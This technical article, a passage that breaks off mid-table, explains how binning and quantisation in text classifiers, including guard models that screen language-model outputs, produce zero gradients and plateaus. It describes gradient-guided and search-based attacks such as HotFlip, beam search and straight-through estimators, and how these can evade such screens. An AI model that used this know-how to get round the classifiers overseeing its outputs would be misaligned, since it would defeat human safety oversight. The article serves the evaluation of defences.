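# Robustness of discretised text classifiers to gradient-guided and search-based attacks

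## Classifiers that screen language model outputs, and where they discretise

A screening classifier is a model that checks whether a user's prompt or a language model's output should be flagged. Chatbot companies run these classifiers alongside the language model to block hate speech, incitement to violence and similar material. Engineers often call them guard models or guardrails. Similar classifiers sort news by topic, judge whether a film review is favourable, or detect machine-written text. Much of the published work on attacks uses these other classifiers, for which the texts are harmless and the right answer is easy to check.

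Most text classifiers compute with continuous numbers. Some also discretise, meaning they map many input values to one of a limited set of values, as when a program rounds 0.93 to 0.9. Binning and quantisation are both forms of this. Engineers discretise to save memory, to make decisions easier to explain, or in the hope that the classifier will ignore small changes to its input. The inputs that a discretising step maps to the same value form a cell, and while a text stays inside its cell, nothing downstream of the step changes. A region over which the classifier's score does not change is called a plateau. An attacker on a plateau gets no sign of progress, even if the nearest misclassified text is one word away, so it is hard to check whether the classifier does ignore small changes.

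### From text to verdict

A classifier that flags any text about sport can serve as a harmless stand-in for a real screen. Given the sentence "The striker scored twice in the final", a tokeniser first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up each token's number. A table then turns each number into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of real numbers. The layers of a neural network mix these vectors, so that the one at "striker" comes to reflect the rest of the sentence. The classifier uses the mixed vectors to compute features, which are quantities relevant to its decision. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows that one feature in a news-topic classifier responds to tokens about sports statistics.

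The last stages of a classifier turn features into a score and the score into a verdict. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which screens prompts in Bangla, computes class probabilities as softmax(*Wφ*(*x*) + *b*), where *φ*(*x*) is the feature vector of the text *x*, *W* and *b* are learned weights, and softmax makes the probabilities sum to one. It refuses the prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt for review if the largest class probability is 0.55 or less, and allows it if not.

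Other screens are themselves language models. Meta's Llama Guard answers with "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. According to *TWGuard* (2026), its score is the probability *p* of that token if the token is "unsafe", and 1 − *p* if it is "safe". Because the score is graded, someone has to choose the threshold for classifying a text as unsafe. The usual choice is 0.5, but in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models on Southeast Asian languages, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B achieved their best F1 scores with a threshold near 0.1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that are flagged).

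### Where the steps enter

Every screen discretises when it applies a threshold to its score, and designers can add other discrete steps earlier. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) replace each word with a code shared by similarly spelled words before the sentence reaches a classifier. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduce each feature of a whole text to 0 or 1. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a toxicity classifier whose only input is whether certain units inside a language model switched on.

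Services also discretise at the last stage, when they report results. Google's *Safety and content filters*, part of the Gemini documentation, describes a filter that gives each response a probability score and a severity score between 0 and 1, then sorts each score into one of four levels from negligible to high. The operator chooses the level at which blocking starts. The documentation describes the scores as rounded to one decimal place, but its sample output shows 0.95422274 beside the level "HIGH", so anyone who receives that output also gets the fine-grained score. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes a text classifier that grades severity from 0 to 7 and, on request, merges neighbouring grades into 0, 2, 4 and 6. Microsoft grades the outputs of models on its Foundry platform as safe, low, medium or high.

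| Where the step sits | What it does | Example | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Cuts text into entries from a fixed vocabulary | The subword tokeniser of BERT, a widely used text model | Text classifiers in general |
| Word codes | Gives a group of words one shared code | Typo-resistant codes by Jones and colleagues | Sentiment and sentence-pair classifiers |
| Binned features | Sorts a quantity computed over the whole text into ranges | Summed features cut to 0 or 1 by Gallifant and colleagues | Jailbreak and toxicity detectors |
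| Codebooks | Replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a finite list | VQ-VAE, a vector-quantised autoencoder | Image and speech models |
| Tree splits | Compares one feature with a learned threshold | XGBoost, a library for building ensembles of decision trees | Classifiers on numerical features, text embeddings included |
| Activations | Reduces a unit's output to on or off | The firing rule in *Qwen-Scope* | Toxicity classifier |
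| Weights | Stores the model's parameters in a few bits | Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, with 4-bit weights | Guard model |
| Reported scores | Shows a level in place of a number | The four levels of Google | Filter on language model outputs |

The weights row differs from the others because rounding the parameters changes the function the classifier computes but does not by itself make that function flat.

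Text is discrete even before a tokeniser splits it, since no word lies halfway between "good" and "dull". *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason why altering text to fool a classifier is harder than altering images. Attackers have long worked around this discreteness, but tokenisation can still obstruct methods that follow the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. Jones and colleagues point out that a typo can change the number of pieces into which BERT's tokeniser cuts a word, which leaves the standard gradient-based search with no fixed set of embeddings to adjust. But a simple search through typos, without gradients, still cut BERT's average accuracy on six sentence-classification tasks from 86.2% to 6.6%.

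The embedding table partly undoes the discreteness of text. Words are still separate points, but the network also assigns a score to every point between them, and that score normally varies smoothly. An attacker can therefore use the slope at the current embedding to guess which replacement word would lower the score. Almost any replacement also changes the score a little, so an attacker using trial and error can tell which changes help. A second discretisation, placed after the embedding, can remove both advantages by making the slope zero almost everywhere and leaving the score exactly the same after many replacements. The classifier becomes more robust only if this also removes the replacements that flip the verdict.

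### Binarised sparse-autoencoder features

A fairly recent family of classifiers discretises at exactly this point. Single units in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor evidence for a decision that somebody may have to explain. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the model's internal vector **x** as a much longer vector **h** in which most entries are zero. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

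$$\mathbf{h}=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{h}+b_{\text{dec}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert_1$$

Here *σ* is usually a function that sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the loss 𝓛, whose first term is lower when the decoder can rebuild **x** from **h**, and whose second term penalises large or numerous nonzero entries in **h**. Ideally, each entry then corresponds to one recognisable concept, as the sports-statistics feature above does.

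Gallifant and colleagues took ready-made sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, with roughly 16,000 to 131,000 features each. The autoencoder produces a feature vector **f**ₜ for each token *t*. They add these up over the text and cut each total *F*[*i*] at a threshold:

$$\mathbf{F}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{f}_t,\qquad F_{\text{bin}}[i]=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } F[i]>1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

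A logistic regression computes the score by taking a weighted sum of the resulting bits and converting it to a probability. It is the only part they train.

Suppose the sports-statistics feature has activation 0.8 at "scored" and 0.6 at "twice". The total is 1.4, so the bit is 1. A rewording that lowers the total to 1.1 leaves the bit unchanged, but one that lowers it to 0.9 switches the bit off, and the weighted sum jumps by that feature's whole weight. The weighted sum therefore stays constant until a total crosses its threshold, which may be close. With 16,000 bits there are 2 to the power 16,000 conceivable combinations, and a change of wording can push any of thousands of totals across its threshold.

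The method works reasonably well on clean text. The tasks included screening for harmful prompts, detecting toxicity in several languages, and detecting jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a language model drop its safety rules). Macro F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) was above 0.8 overall, and the larger models averaged above 0.85. In the plots, which show jailbreak detection together with the other text tasks, binarised features beat both word counts and a logistic regression on the model's raw internal vectors. The results in the toxicity table are much closer. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the autoencoder features scored 0.794 and the raw vectors 0.792; at an earlier layer, the raw vectors scored higher, 0.772 to 0.759. Dugan and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which classifiers on such features only matched classifiers on raw vectors. The case for these classifiers is therefore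 that they are easier to inspect, with little or no loss of accuracy.

Gallifant and colleagues write that removing weak activations makes the features more robust, but they report no attacks on their classifiers and list behaviour under adversarial conditions as a limitation.

The toxicity classifier in *Qwen-Scope* has even fewer parts. A feature counts as firing on a text if its activation is above zero at any token. For each of 13 languages, the developers took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples, computed how much more often each feature fired on the toxic ones, and kept the one to ten features with the largest difference. The classifier flags a text if any of these features fires. It has no learned weights, but its F1 on 1,000 held-out English examples exceeded 0.90 with both Qwen models tested. That figure is for the best layer, which was chosen on the same held-out examples, so it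 is probably slightly too high. To evade the classifier, an attacker has to silence every chosen feature at every token, but there may be only one such feature. The classifier outputs only yes or no, but the underlying activations are continuous, and anyone who has the model can read them.

Classifiers can use sparse autoencoder features without converting them to bits. To detect machine-written text, Dugan and colleagues take each feature's largest activation over the text and keep it as a real number.

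### Attacks and access

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within a set of allowed changes, so that the classifier gets it wrong. For images, the allowed changes are usually small shifts in pixel values. For text, they may be typos, synonyms or rewritten sentences, and Goyal and colleagues sort attacks into character, word and sentence level to match. *B*(*x*) is the set of all texts that the attacker may make from *x*. Jones and colleagues allow one edit in every word, as long as its first and last letters do not change, so "the movie was miserable" may become "thae mvie wis misreable". Those four words have 431,842,320 allowed versions.

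How much an attacker can see of the classifier matters as much as what they can change. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only submit texts and observe the outputs. Goyal and colleagues describe attackers who use these outputs to train a substitute model and then attack the substitute. If the outputs include numerical scores, the attacker can run a score-based attack, which uses the scores to guide a search without gradients. If the output is only "flagged" or "not flagged", the attacker is limited to a verdict-only attack, also called a hard-label attack. Different people can have different access to the same classifier. For example, a chatbot's operator may receive the score with every response, while the user notices only that no response arrived.

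### Robust accuracy and attack accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of examples that the classifier *f* gets right under every allowed change. Attack accuracy is the share that it still gets right after one particular attack *a*, which turns each text *x* into some text *a*(*x*) in *B*(*x*). With *y* for the correct label and **1**[·] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, Jones and colleagues define them as

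$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]\Big],\qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{attack}}(f;a)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(a(x))=y]\big]$$

Robust accuracy is never higher than attack accuracy, because the minimum over all of *B*(*x*) cannot exceed the value at any one member. How much lower it is depends on the attack. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 film reviews correctly, and some allowed typo would flip its answer on 60 of those 90, its robust accuracy is 30%. A search that finds the typo in only 15 of the 60 cases gives an attack accuracy of 75%, and an attack that returns every text unchanged gives 90%.

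It is usually impossible to compute a classifier's true accuracy under attack, because *B*(*x*), the set of allowed alterations of a sentence, is too large to search in full. Giving several words the same code makes the search smaller, because a classifier that sees only codes needs just one test for each distinct encoding of the altered sentences. Jones and colleagues could therefore try every possible encoding for their best system, which gave an average accuracy of 71.3%. Under a beam search, which follows only the few most promising edits at each step, the figure was 73.4%. The gap is small because the codes left few possibilities for the beam search to miss. For a rival defence, a spelling corrector in front of BERT, they had only the beam-search accuracy of 35.3%, and they expected the true accuracy to be far lower.

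Plateaus make this overestimate worse. A search that keeps an edit only when the score improves keeps no edits on a plateau, so it returns the original text. The reported accuracy under attack then equals the accuracy on clean text.

### What each side wants from a screen

An attacker trying to evade a screening classifier wants harmful text to keep its meaning and go unflagged. Getting harmless text flagged does not help, and neither does a rewording that passes because it removes the harmful content. *B*(*x*) should therefore contain every text with the same harmful meaning as *x*. Nobody can list that set the way one can list typos, so tests of these classifiers measure attack accuracies because exact robust accuracy can't be computed. When the classifier screens outputs, the attacker must also get the language model to write the altered text.

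The defender could defeat every such attack by flagging every text, but this would also flag all the safe ones. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, defines the false-positive rate as the share of safe texts that the classifier flags. At a rate of 5%, a service with a million harmless responses a day would block 50,000 of them. *TWGuard* reports, from its developers' own deployments, that false positives can badly degrade the user's experience and raise maintenance costs.

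Summary measures such as F1 can hide this problem. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), four guard models had overall F1 scores between 82.75 and 84.91. But on harmless prompts seeded with suspicious-looking trigger words, LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms, while WildGuard and Qwen3Guard raised more as the number of trigger words increased. Dugan and colleagues found that, on one test set of machine-written and human text, their autoencoder-based copy of a neural detector had a slightly better F1 than the original (76.1 against 75.2), but caught fewer of the machine-written texts when the false-positive rate was held at 5% (47.8% against 53.2%).

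When the score is continuous, the defender can easily hold the false-positive rate at a chosen value by adjusting the threshold. A coarse score allows fewer thresholds. The four levels in Google's filter allow three blocking thresholds. The yes-or-no rule in *Qwen-Scope* has no threshold on its output, so its operator would have to change the set of features, or the activation level that counts as firing, to lower the false-positive rate.

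## Why binning produces zero gradients

The gradient of a classifier's score is a list of slopes, one for every number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a function *f* of a single number *x*, the slope is the derivative

$$f'(x)=\lim_{h\to 0}\frac{f(x+h)-f(x)}{h}$$

With a slope of 0.98, raising *x* by 0.001 raises the score by about 0.00098. An attacker who wants a lower score changes each number slightly in the direction opposite to its slope, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. The best-known attack of this type on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD), which also moves the altered image back towards the original whenever the two differ by too much. If every slope is zero, the attack never changes the numbers from their starting values.

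### The chain rule

A neural network applies many functions in sequence, and the chain rule gives the slope of the whole sequence as the product of the slopes of its parts. If *u* = *a*(*x*), *v* = *b*(*u*) and the score is *s* = *c*(*v*), then

$$\frac{ds}{dx}=c'(v)\cdot b'(u)\cdot a'(x)$$

Suppose *u* changes twice as fast as *x*, *v* three times as fast as *u*, and *s* half as fast as *v*. Then *s* changes 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3 times as fast as *x*. When the quantities are vectors, each slope becomes a Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. The product then becomes a matrix product.

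Software computes this product starting from the output. According to TensorFlow's *Automatic Differentiation and Gradients*, the library records each operation as the network runs forwards, then goes through the list in reverse. Developers use this procedure during training to adjust the network's weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses it to find out how to adjust the input.

### The slope of a step

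Rounding *x* down to a multiple of the bin width *w* gives *q*(*x*) = *w*⌊*x*/*w*⌋, where ⌊·⌋ rounds down to the nearest integer. If *x* is strictly inside a bin, at distance *d* from the nearest edge, then *q*(*x* + *h*) = *q*(*x*) whenever 0 < |*h*| < *d*. The fraction (*q*(*x* + *h*) − *q*(*x*))/*h* is therefore 0 for all such *h*, so its limit, the derivative of *q* at *x*, is also 0.

The derivative does not exist at an edge. With *w* = 0.1 and *x* = 0.6, a small move to the right leaves *q* at 0.6, so the slope is 0. A small move of size *h* to the left lowers *q* by 0.1, so the slope is 0.1/*h*, which grows without limit as *h* shrinks. The edges are isolated points, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of landing on one, so the derivative is zero "almost everywhere".

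Narrower bins make the jumps smaller but leave the slope between them at zero. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a staircase function with 255 steps per unit, which closely approximates a straight line. Applying this function to the input of a very sensitive network leaves the network almost as sensitive but makes its gradient zero. CLEVER, which uses sampled gradients to estimate how large an input change a network can withstand, would then sample only zeros and rate the network as highly robust.

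Goodfellow also points out that digital computers round every number, so every function they compute is a staircase. Ordinary networks still have useful gradients because the software calculates slopes using a formula for each operation, such as 2*x* for the slope of *x*², rather than by comparing rounded outputs. These formulas ignore the computer's rounding, but the formula for an explicit rounding operation gives a slope of zero.

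The same argument covers the other common steps:

- **The sign function** returns +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, so it has two cells and a single edge at zero. *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the exact gradient with respect to anything computed before the sign function is therefore zero, and that this remains true if the rounding is random.
- **A tree split** tests whether a feature exceeds a threshold. Its gradient is undefined at the threshold and zero elsewhere, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) puts it. The tests in a tree lead to a leaf that holds a constant, and an ensemble, by the definition in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025), adds up one constant from each tree. A sum of constants is flat too. Adding trees cuts the input space into smaller cells, so the ensemble can follow a smooth curve closely while its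 slope stays at zero.
- **Nearest-codeword assignment** replaces a vector **z** with the closest entry in a codebook. Suppose the closest entry is at distance 1.0 and the next closest at 1.4. Moving **z** by less than 0.2 keeps the first distance below 1.2 and the second above 1.2, so the output does not change and every entry of the Jacobian is zero. Only where two entries tie for closest is there an edge.

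The derivative of a codebook lookup is zero inside each cell and undefined only at the edges. Writers on codebooks often describe this differently. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), which introduced the VQ-VAE, says there is "no real gradient defined" for the lookup, and *Generative Models* (2026) calls the mapping non-differentiable. For training, a zero derivative is as useless as an undefined one.

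### One zero factor

In a text classifier, *x* might be a number in an embedding, *a* the layers that turn embeddings into a feature, *q* the binning step, and *c* the function that turns the binned feature into a score. The slope of the score with respect to the embedding is then

$$\frac{ds}{dx}=c'(q(u))\cdot 0\cdot a'(x)=0$$

however steep *a* and *c* are. When a classifier bins a thousand features separately, the Jacobian of the binning step has a thousand zeros on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so the whole product is zero. In the binarised detectors of Gallifant and colleagues, the score therefore has zero gradient with respect to every embedding of every token in the text, unless some feature's total sits exactly on its threshold.

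The discretisation step blocks gradients only to the parts of a model that come before it. The logistic regression in those detectors comes after it, so it trains normally, as does the decoder in a VQ-VAE. The VQ-VAE's encoder comes before the step and would learn nothing from the reconstruction error without a straight-through estimator, which applies the step in the forward pass but treats it as the identity when computing gradients.

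Quantities that the network computes before the step also keep their gradients. The threshold at the end of every classifier therefore does not hinder an attacker with white-box access, who can differentiate the score instead of the thresholded label.

### A worked example

A classifier that flags texts about sport computes one feature, *x*, and rounds it down to a multiple of 0.1 to get *q*. It then computes the logit, 4*q* − 2.2, and applies the sigmoid function, σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), to convert the logit to a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score is at least 0.5, which happens when the logit is at least zero.

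For a text with *x* = 0.612, *q* is 0.6, the logit is 0.2 and the score is 0.550, so the classifier flags it. The gradient is zero. An edit that lowers *x* by 0.01 leaves *q* and the score unchanged, but an edit that lowers *x* by 0.02, to 0.592, reduces *q* to 0.5 and the logit to −0.2, so the text passes.

Without the bins, the logit would be 4*x* − 2.2, which is zero at *x* = 0.55. At *x* = 0.612 the score would have a slope of about 0.98, so an attacker would know to lower *x*.

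| *x* | Score without bins | Verdict without bins | *q* | Score with bins | Verdict with bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.612 | 0.562 | Flag | 0.6 | 0.550 | Flag |
| 0.602 | 0.552 | Flag | 0.6 | 0.550 | Flag |
| 0.592 | 0.542 | Flag | 0.5 | 0.450 | Pass |
| 0.549 | 0.499 | Pass | 0.5 | 0.450 | Pass |

The binned classifier is easier to evade in this example. Rounding down moved the boundary from 0.55 to 0.6, so an attacker has to lower *x* by just over 0.012 to evade it, compared with just over 0.062 for the unbinned classifier. Testing both with a gradient attack would make the binned classifier look more robust.

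Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.1 turns every *x* from 0.55 up to 0.65 into 0.6 and every *x* from 0.45 up to 0.55 into 0.5, so the boundary is at 0.55 again. This classifier assigns every possible input the same label as the unbinned one, so the two have the same robust accuracy under any set of allowed changes, even though only the unbinned one has a useful gradient.

A gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, but an attacker's edits to text are always finite. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022), a statistics paper about interpreting models, explains that most observations in tree models lie on flat pieces where the derivative is zero, but a large enough step will often cross a jump. Similarly, swapping one word moves an embedding a long way, and the features computed from it may cross several bin edges at once.

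### Paths around the step

The gradient survives if the input can also reach the score without passing through the step. For a logit *c*(*q*(*x*), *x*) that depends on both the binned and the raw value,

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,c(q(x),x)=\frac{\partial c}{\partial q}\cdot 0+\frac{\partial c}{\partial x}$$

and the second term remains. Suppose the sport classifier used the logit 3*q* + *x* − 2.2. At *x* = 0.612 its slope is 1, a quarter of what it would be without binning, but it has the right sign. An attacker who follows it downwards crosses the edge at 0.6, and the verdict flips.

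Paths that carry the gradient around a rounding or binning step are common in modern networks. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer reads from a shared vector and adds its result back to it. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as the residual stream. If the step sits inside one layer, the gradient still flows along the stream past that layer, but no such path remains if the designer rounds the stream itself or bins everything the final classifier reads.

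A gradient that remains nonzero after binning can still point an attack in the wrong direction. With the logit 5*q* − *x* − 2.2, the slope at *x* = 0.612 is −1, so a gradient attack raises *x* to lower the logit. The logit falls only from 0.188 to 0.11 at *x* = 0.69, then jumps to 0.6 at *x* = 0.70. Lowering *x* to 0.59 would have reduced the logit to −0.29 and changed the classification. The gradient reflects only the continuous part of the classifier, and the binned part can move the logit in the opposite direction.

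### Rounded activations and rounded weights

Engineers use "quantisation" both for rounding a network's activations (the values its units compute from each input) and for rounding its weights (the parameters it learned in training). Only rounding activations necessarily puts a step between input and score. If a developer rounds a weight from 3.97 to 4, the logit changes from 3.97*x* − 2.2 to 4*x* − 2.2, and its slope changes from 3.97 to 4. The weight is rounded before any input arrives, so the derivative with respect to *x* does not pass through the rounding step. Training is harder because it requires the derivative with respect to the weight, which does pass through that step.

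Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They rounded either the weights alone or the weights and most of the activations, using 1 to 4 bits. One of their attacks, ZOO, estimates gradients by comparing the scores of two nearby images. It reduced the accuracy of the full-precision network and all four weight-only networks to 0%. The networks with rounded activations still had accuracies between 56% and 83%.

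Bernhard and colleagues attribute this to where the two images that ZOO compares fall relative to the bin edges. If every activation stays in its bin, the scores are identical and the estimated slope is zero. If an activation crosses an edge, the score jumps and the estimated slope is enormous. Neither estimate helps the attacker. However, the four networks were not robust. A related attack that used a straight-through estimator cut their accuracy to between 5% and 11%.

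Huang and colleagues, who write about language models on phones and local servers, treat both kinds of rounding together. They give the standard formula

$$X_q=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\left\lfloor \frac{X}{S}\right\rfloor+Z,\;q_{\min},\;q_{\max}\right)$$

where *S* sets the bin width, *Z* shifts the result, and clip replaces values beyond either end of the range with the end value, so that each end is one very wide cell. From the zero derivative of rounding they conclude that an attacker's gradients appear to vanish in a heavily quantised network. The conclusion holds when *X* is an activation. It does not follow when *X* is a weight, so a guard model stored in 4-bit weights has plateaus for this reason only if it also rounds its activations.

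### When software returns no gradient

An attacker may also get no gradient because the software cannot compute one. HackerNoon's *Debugging Disconnected Gradients in TensorFlow Step by Step* (2025) notes that TensorFlow returns "None" when the calculation leaves the library, uses integers or strings, or includes an operation for which the library has no gradient formula. PyTorch does not track gradients for integer values, as the blog post *Why Autograd Needs Floats, Not Ints* explains. A model with rounded weights might therefore yield no gradient because its software stores numbers as integers, even if its score varies smoothly with the input. Rewriting the calculation with floating-point numbers would restore the gradient, but it would not help with a rounding step, whose correct gradient is zero.

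A zero gradient is easy to confuse with a missing one, since TensorFlow users can ask for zeros in place of "None". Libraries also return zeros by convention, even where no derivative exists. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Torch.round() gradient*, a user shows that the library gives a gradient of 0 for rounding 1.5, which lies exactly on the edge between rounding to 1 and rounding to 2. PyTorch's documentation warns that its method is valid only when every elementary function in the calculation is differentiable. A tester who sees a zero can check it by changing the input slightly. If the score changes, the function has a slope that the software did not report.

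### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves misclassified inputs within reach. Goodfellow's list of ways to do this includes making the gradients zero, making them point in the wrong direction and making them too noisy. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree. On that view, the fully binned sport classifier is an extreme case, and the version with the logit 3*q* + *x* − 2.2 is a mild one.

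The standard classification comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, who examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Some networks learn during training to have misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for the other case, in which the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable. Seven of the nine defences relied on it. New attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially. The obfuscation took three forms:

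- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect. They arise when a defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. The examples include reducing the number of colour levels in an image, and thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of threshold tests.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices at test time, such as resizing and padding each image by random amounts. The gradient for one random choice is a poor guide to the next.
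- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long calculations. PixelDefend, for example, repeatedly adjusts an image towards what a generative model considers likely before classifying it, and the product in the chain rule becomes too small or too large to use.

Binning is a case of shattered gradients. Reducing the number of colour levels is binning, and a row of threshold tests records which bin a pixel value falls into. A classifier that rounds up or down at random would have both shattered and stochastic gradients.

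The term "vanishing gradient" can mislead here because some writers use it for any gradient that disappears. *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA* (2025), for instance, applies it to the sign function. Athalye and colleagues use it for a gradient that shrinks because many factors are each somewhat small, so that fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵. With binning, a single factor is exactly zero, so the gradient is zero whatever the depth of the network.

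### Saturation

A classifier without bins can still produce a zero gradient if its scores are too extreme. The slope of the sigmoid is *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the score, so it shrinks as *s* approaches 0 or 1. Multiplying the logit of the unbinned sport classifier by 1,000 leaves the boundary at 0.55 but raises the logit at *x* = 0.612 to 248. A computer rounds the resulting score to exactly 1, so the slope it computes is 1 × 0 = 0. Softmax, the equivalent of the sigmoid for several classes, saturates in the same way.

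When the sigmoid is saturated, an attacker can divide the logit by 1,000, which restores the slope without changing any verdict, or skip the sigmoid and differentiate the logit directly. Neither method works on the binned classifier, because its logit is also flat and rescaling it only multiplies a zero gradient by a constant. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) makes the same distinction. It uses logits to avoid saturated sigmoids, but still needs a separate treatment for networks that reduce the colour levels of their input.

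Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found masking of this kind in image classifiers with binary weights. They factor the gradient of the training loss into the Jacobian of the logits and the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. This difference is zero when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1. On CIFAR-10, a full-precision network fell to 0% accuracy under PGD, while a binary-weight network with the same architecture kept 27%, or 18% when the attack was restarted from 20 random points. When Gupta and Ajanthan rescaled the logits, which leaves every prediction unchanged, the attack succeeded almost every time. They acknowledge that rescaling has no effect in directions where the Jacobian is zero. In a fully binned classifier, the Jacobian is zero in every direction.

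This result seems to conflict with that of Bernhard and colleagues, whose weight-only networks gained no apparent robustness. But the training methods differed. They report that the logits of their weight-only networks varied about as much as those of the full-precision network, so saturation was probably not a problem there. Some other ways of training with rounded weights seem to produce badly scaled networks whose gradients vanish numerically.

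A defence can also combine saturation and rounding. In *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018) proposed passing each activation through tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends, and then rounding it. They reported 72.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 1-bit activations, against 48.7% at full precision. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, repeated the experiment with 2 bits and added a network that rounds after ReLU6, a function that is a straight line between 0 and 6 and flat outside that range. They ran PGD on each network directly, then tried adversarial images made against a different network.

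| Network | Accuracy under direct PGD | Accuracy on images made against another network |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| Tanh, then rounding | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| ReLU6, then rounding | 48.90% | 59.44% |

A direct attack should do more damage than a transferred one because the attacker knows more about the network. With tanh, the direct attack did less damage, which is a sign of gradient masking. Lin and colleagues use a straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding step, and they attribute the masking mainly to tanh. The network that rounded after ReLU6 showed no sign of masking and was less accurate than the full-precision network under both attacks.

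## Gradient-guided attacks when the gradient is zero

Points between word embeddings do not correspond to any text, so an attacker cannot simply follow the gradient as PGD does with images. The attacker instead uses the gradient to choose which replacement words to try.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced an attack that tries to raise the loss *J*, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. They write each token as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with 1 at the token in use and 0 everywhere else. Swapping token *a* for token *b* at position *i* lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If the loss followed a straight line between the two texts, it would change by the slope for *b* minus the slope for *a*:

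$$J(\mathbf{x}')-J(\mathbf{x})\;\approx\;\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}\;=\;\mathbf{g}_i\cdot(\mathbf{e}_b-\mathbf{e}_a)$$

The right-hand form follows from the chain rule. Here **e**ₐ and **e**_b are the embeddings of the two tokens, and **g**ᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position *i*. The estimate is called first-order because it uses only first derivatives.

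One forward and one backward pass through the classifier give this estimate for every possible swap. Measuring each swap's effect exactly would take a separate forward pass, or 13,800 passes to test every single-character swap in a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that reads news items character by character and sorts them into four topics. The attack used a beam search to make several changes in a row, up to 10% of the characters, and needed to change 4.18% on average. With character swaps alone, it succeeded 98.16% of the time.

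Whole words were much harder to attack. On a film-review sentiment classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a word to be replaced only by one with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they could make the classifier mislabel 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. *OutFlip* (2021) uses the same word-level estimate with similar restrictions.

### Propose, evaluate and keep

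The estimate can be wrong, so an attacker may use it only to propose swaps, then run the classifier on the best few and keep the one that raises the loss most. Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels "The film was pleasant" as positive. Each of its embeddings has two numbers, and the gradient at "pleasant" is (−2, 1).

| Replacement | Embedding minus that of "pleasant" | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
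|---|---|---|---|
| agreeable | (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| nice | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| enjoyable | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.3 | Not tested |

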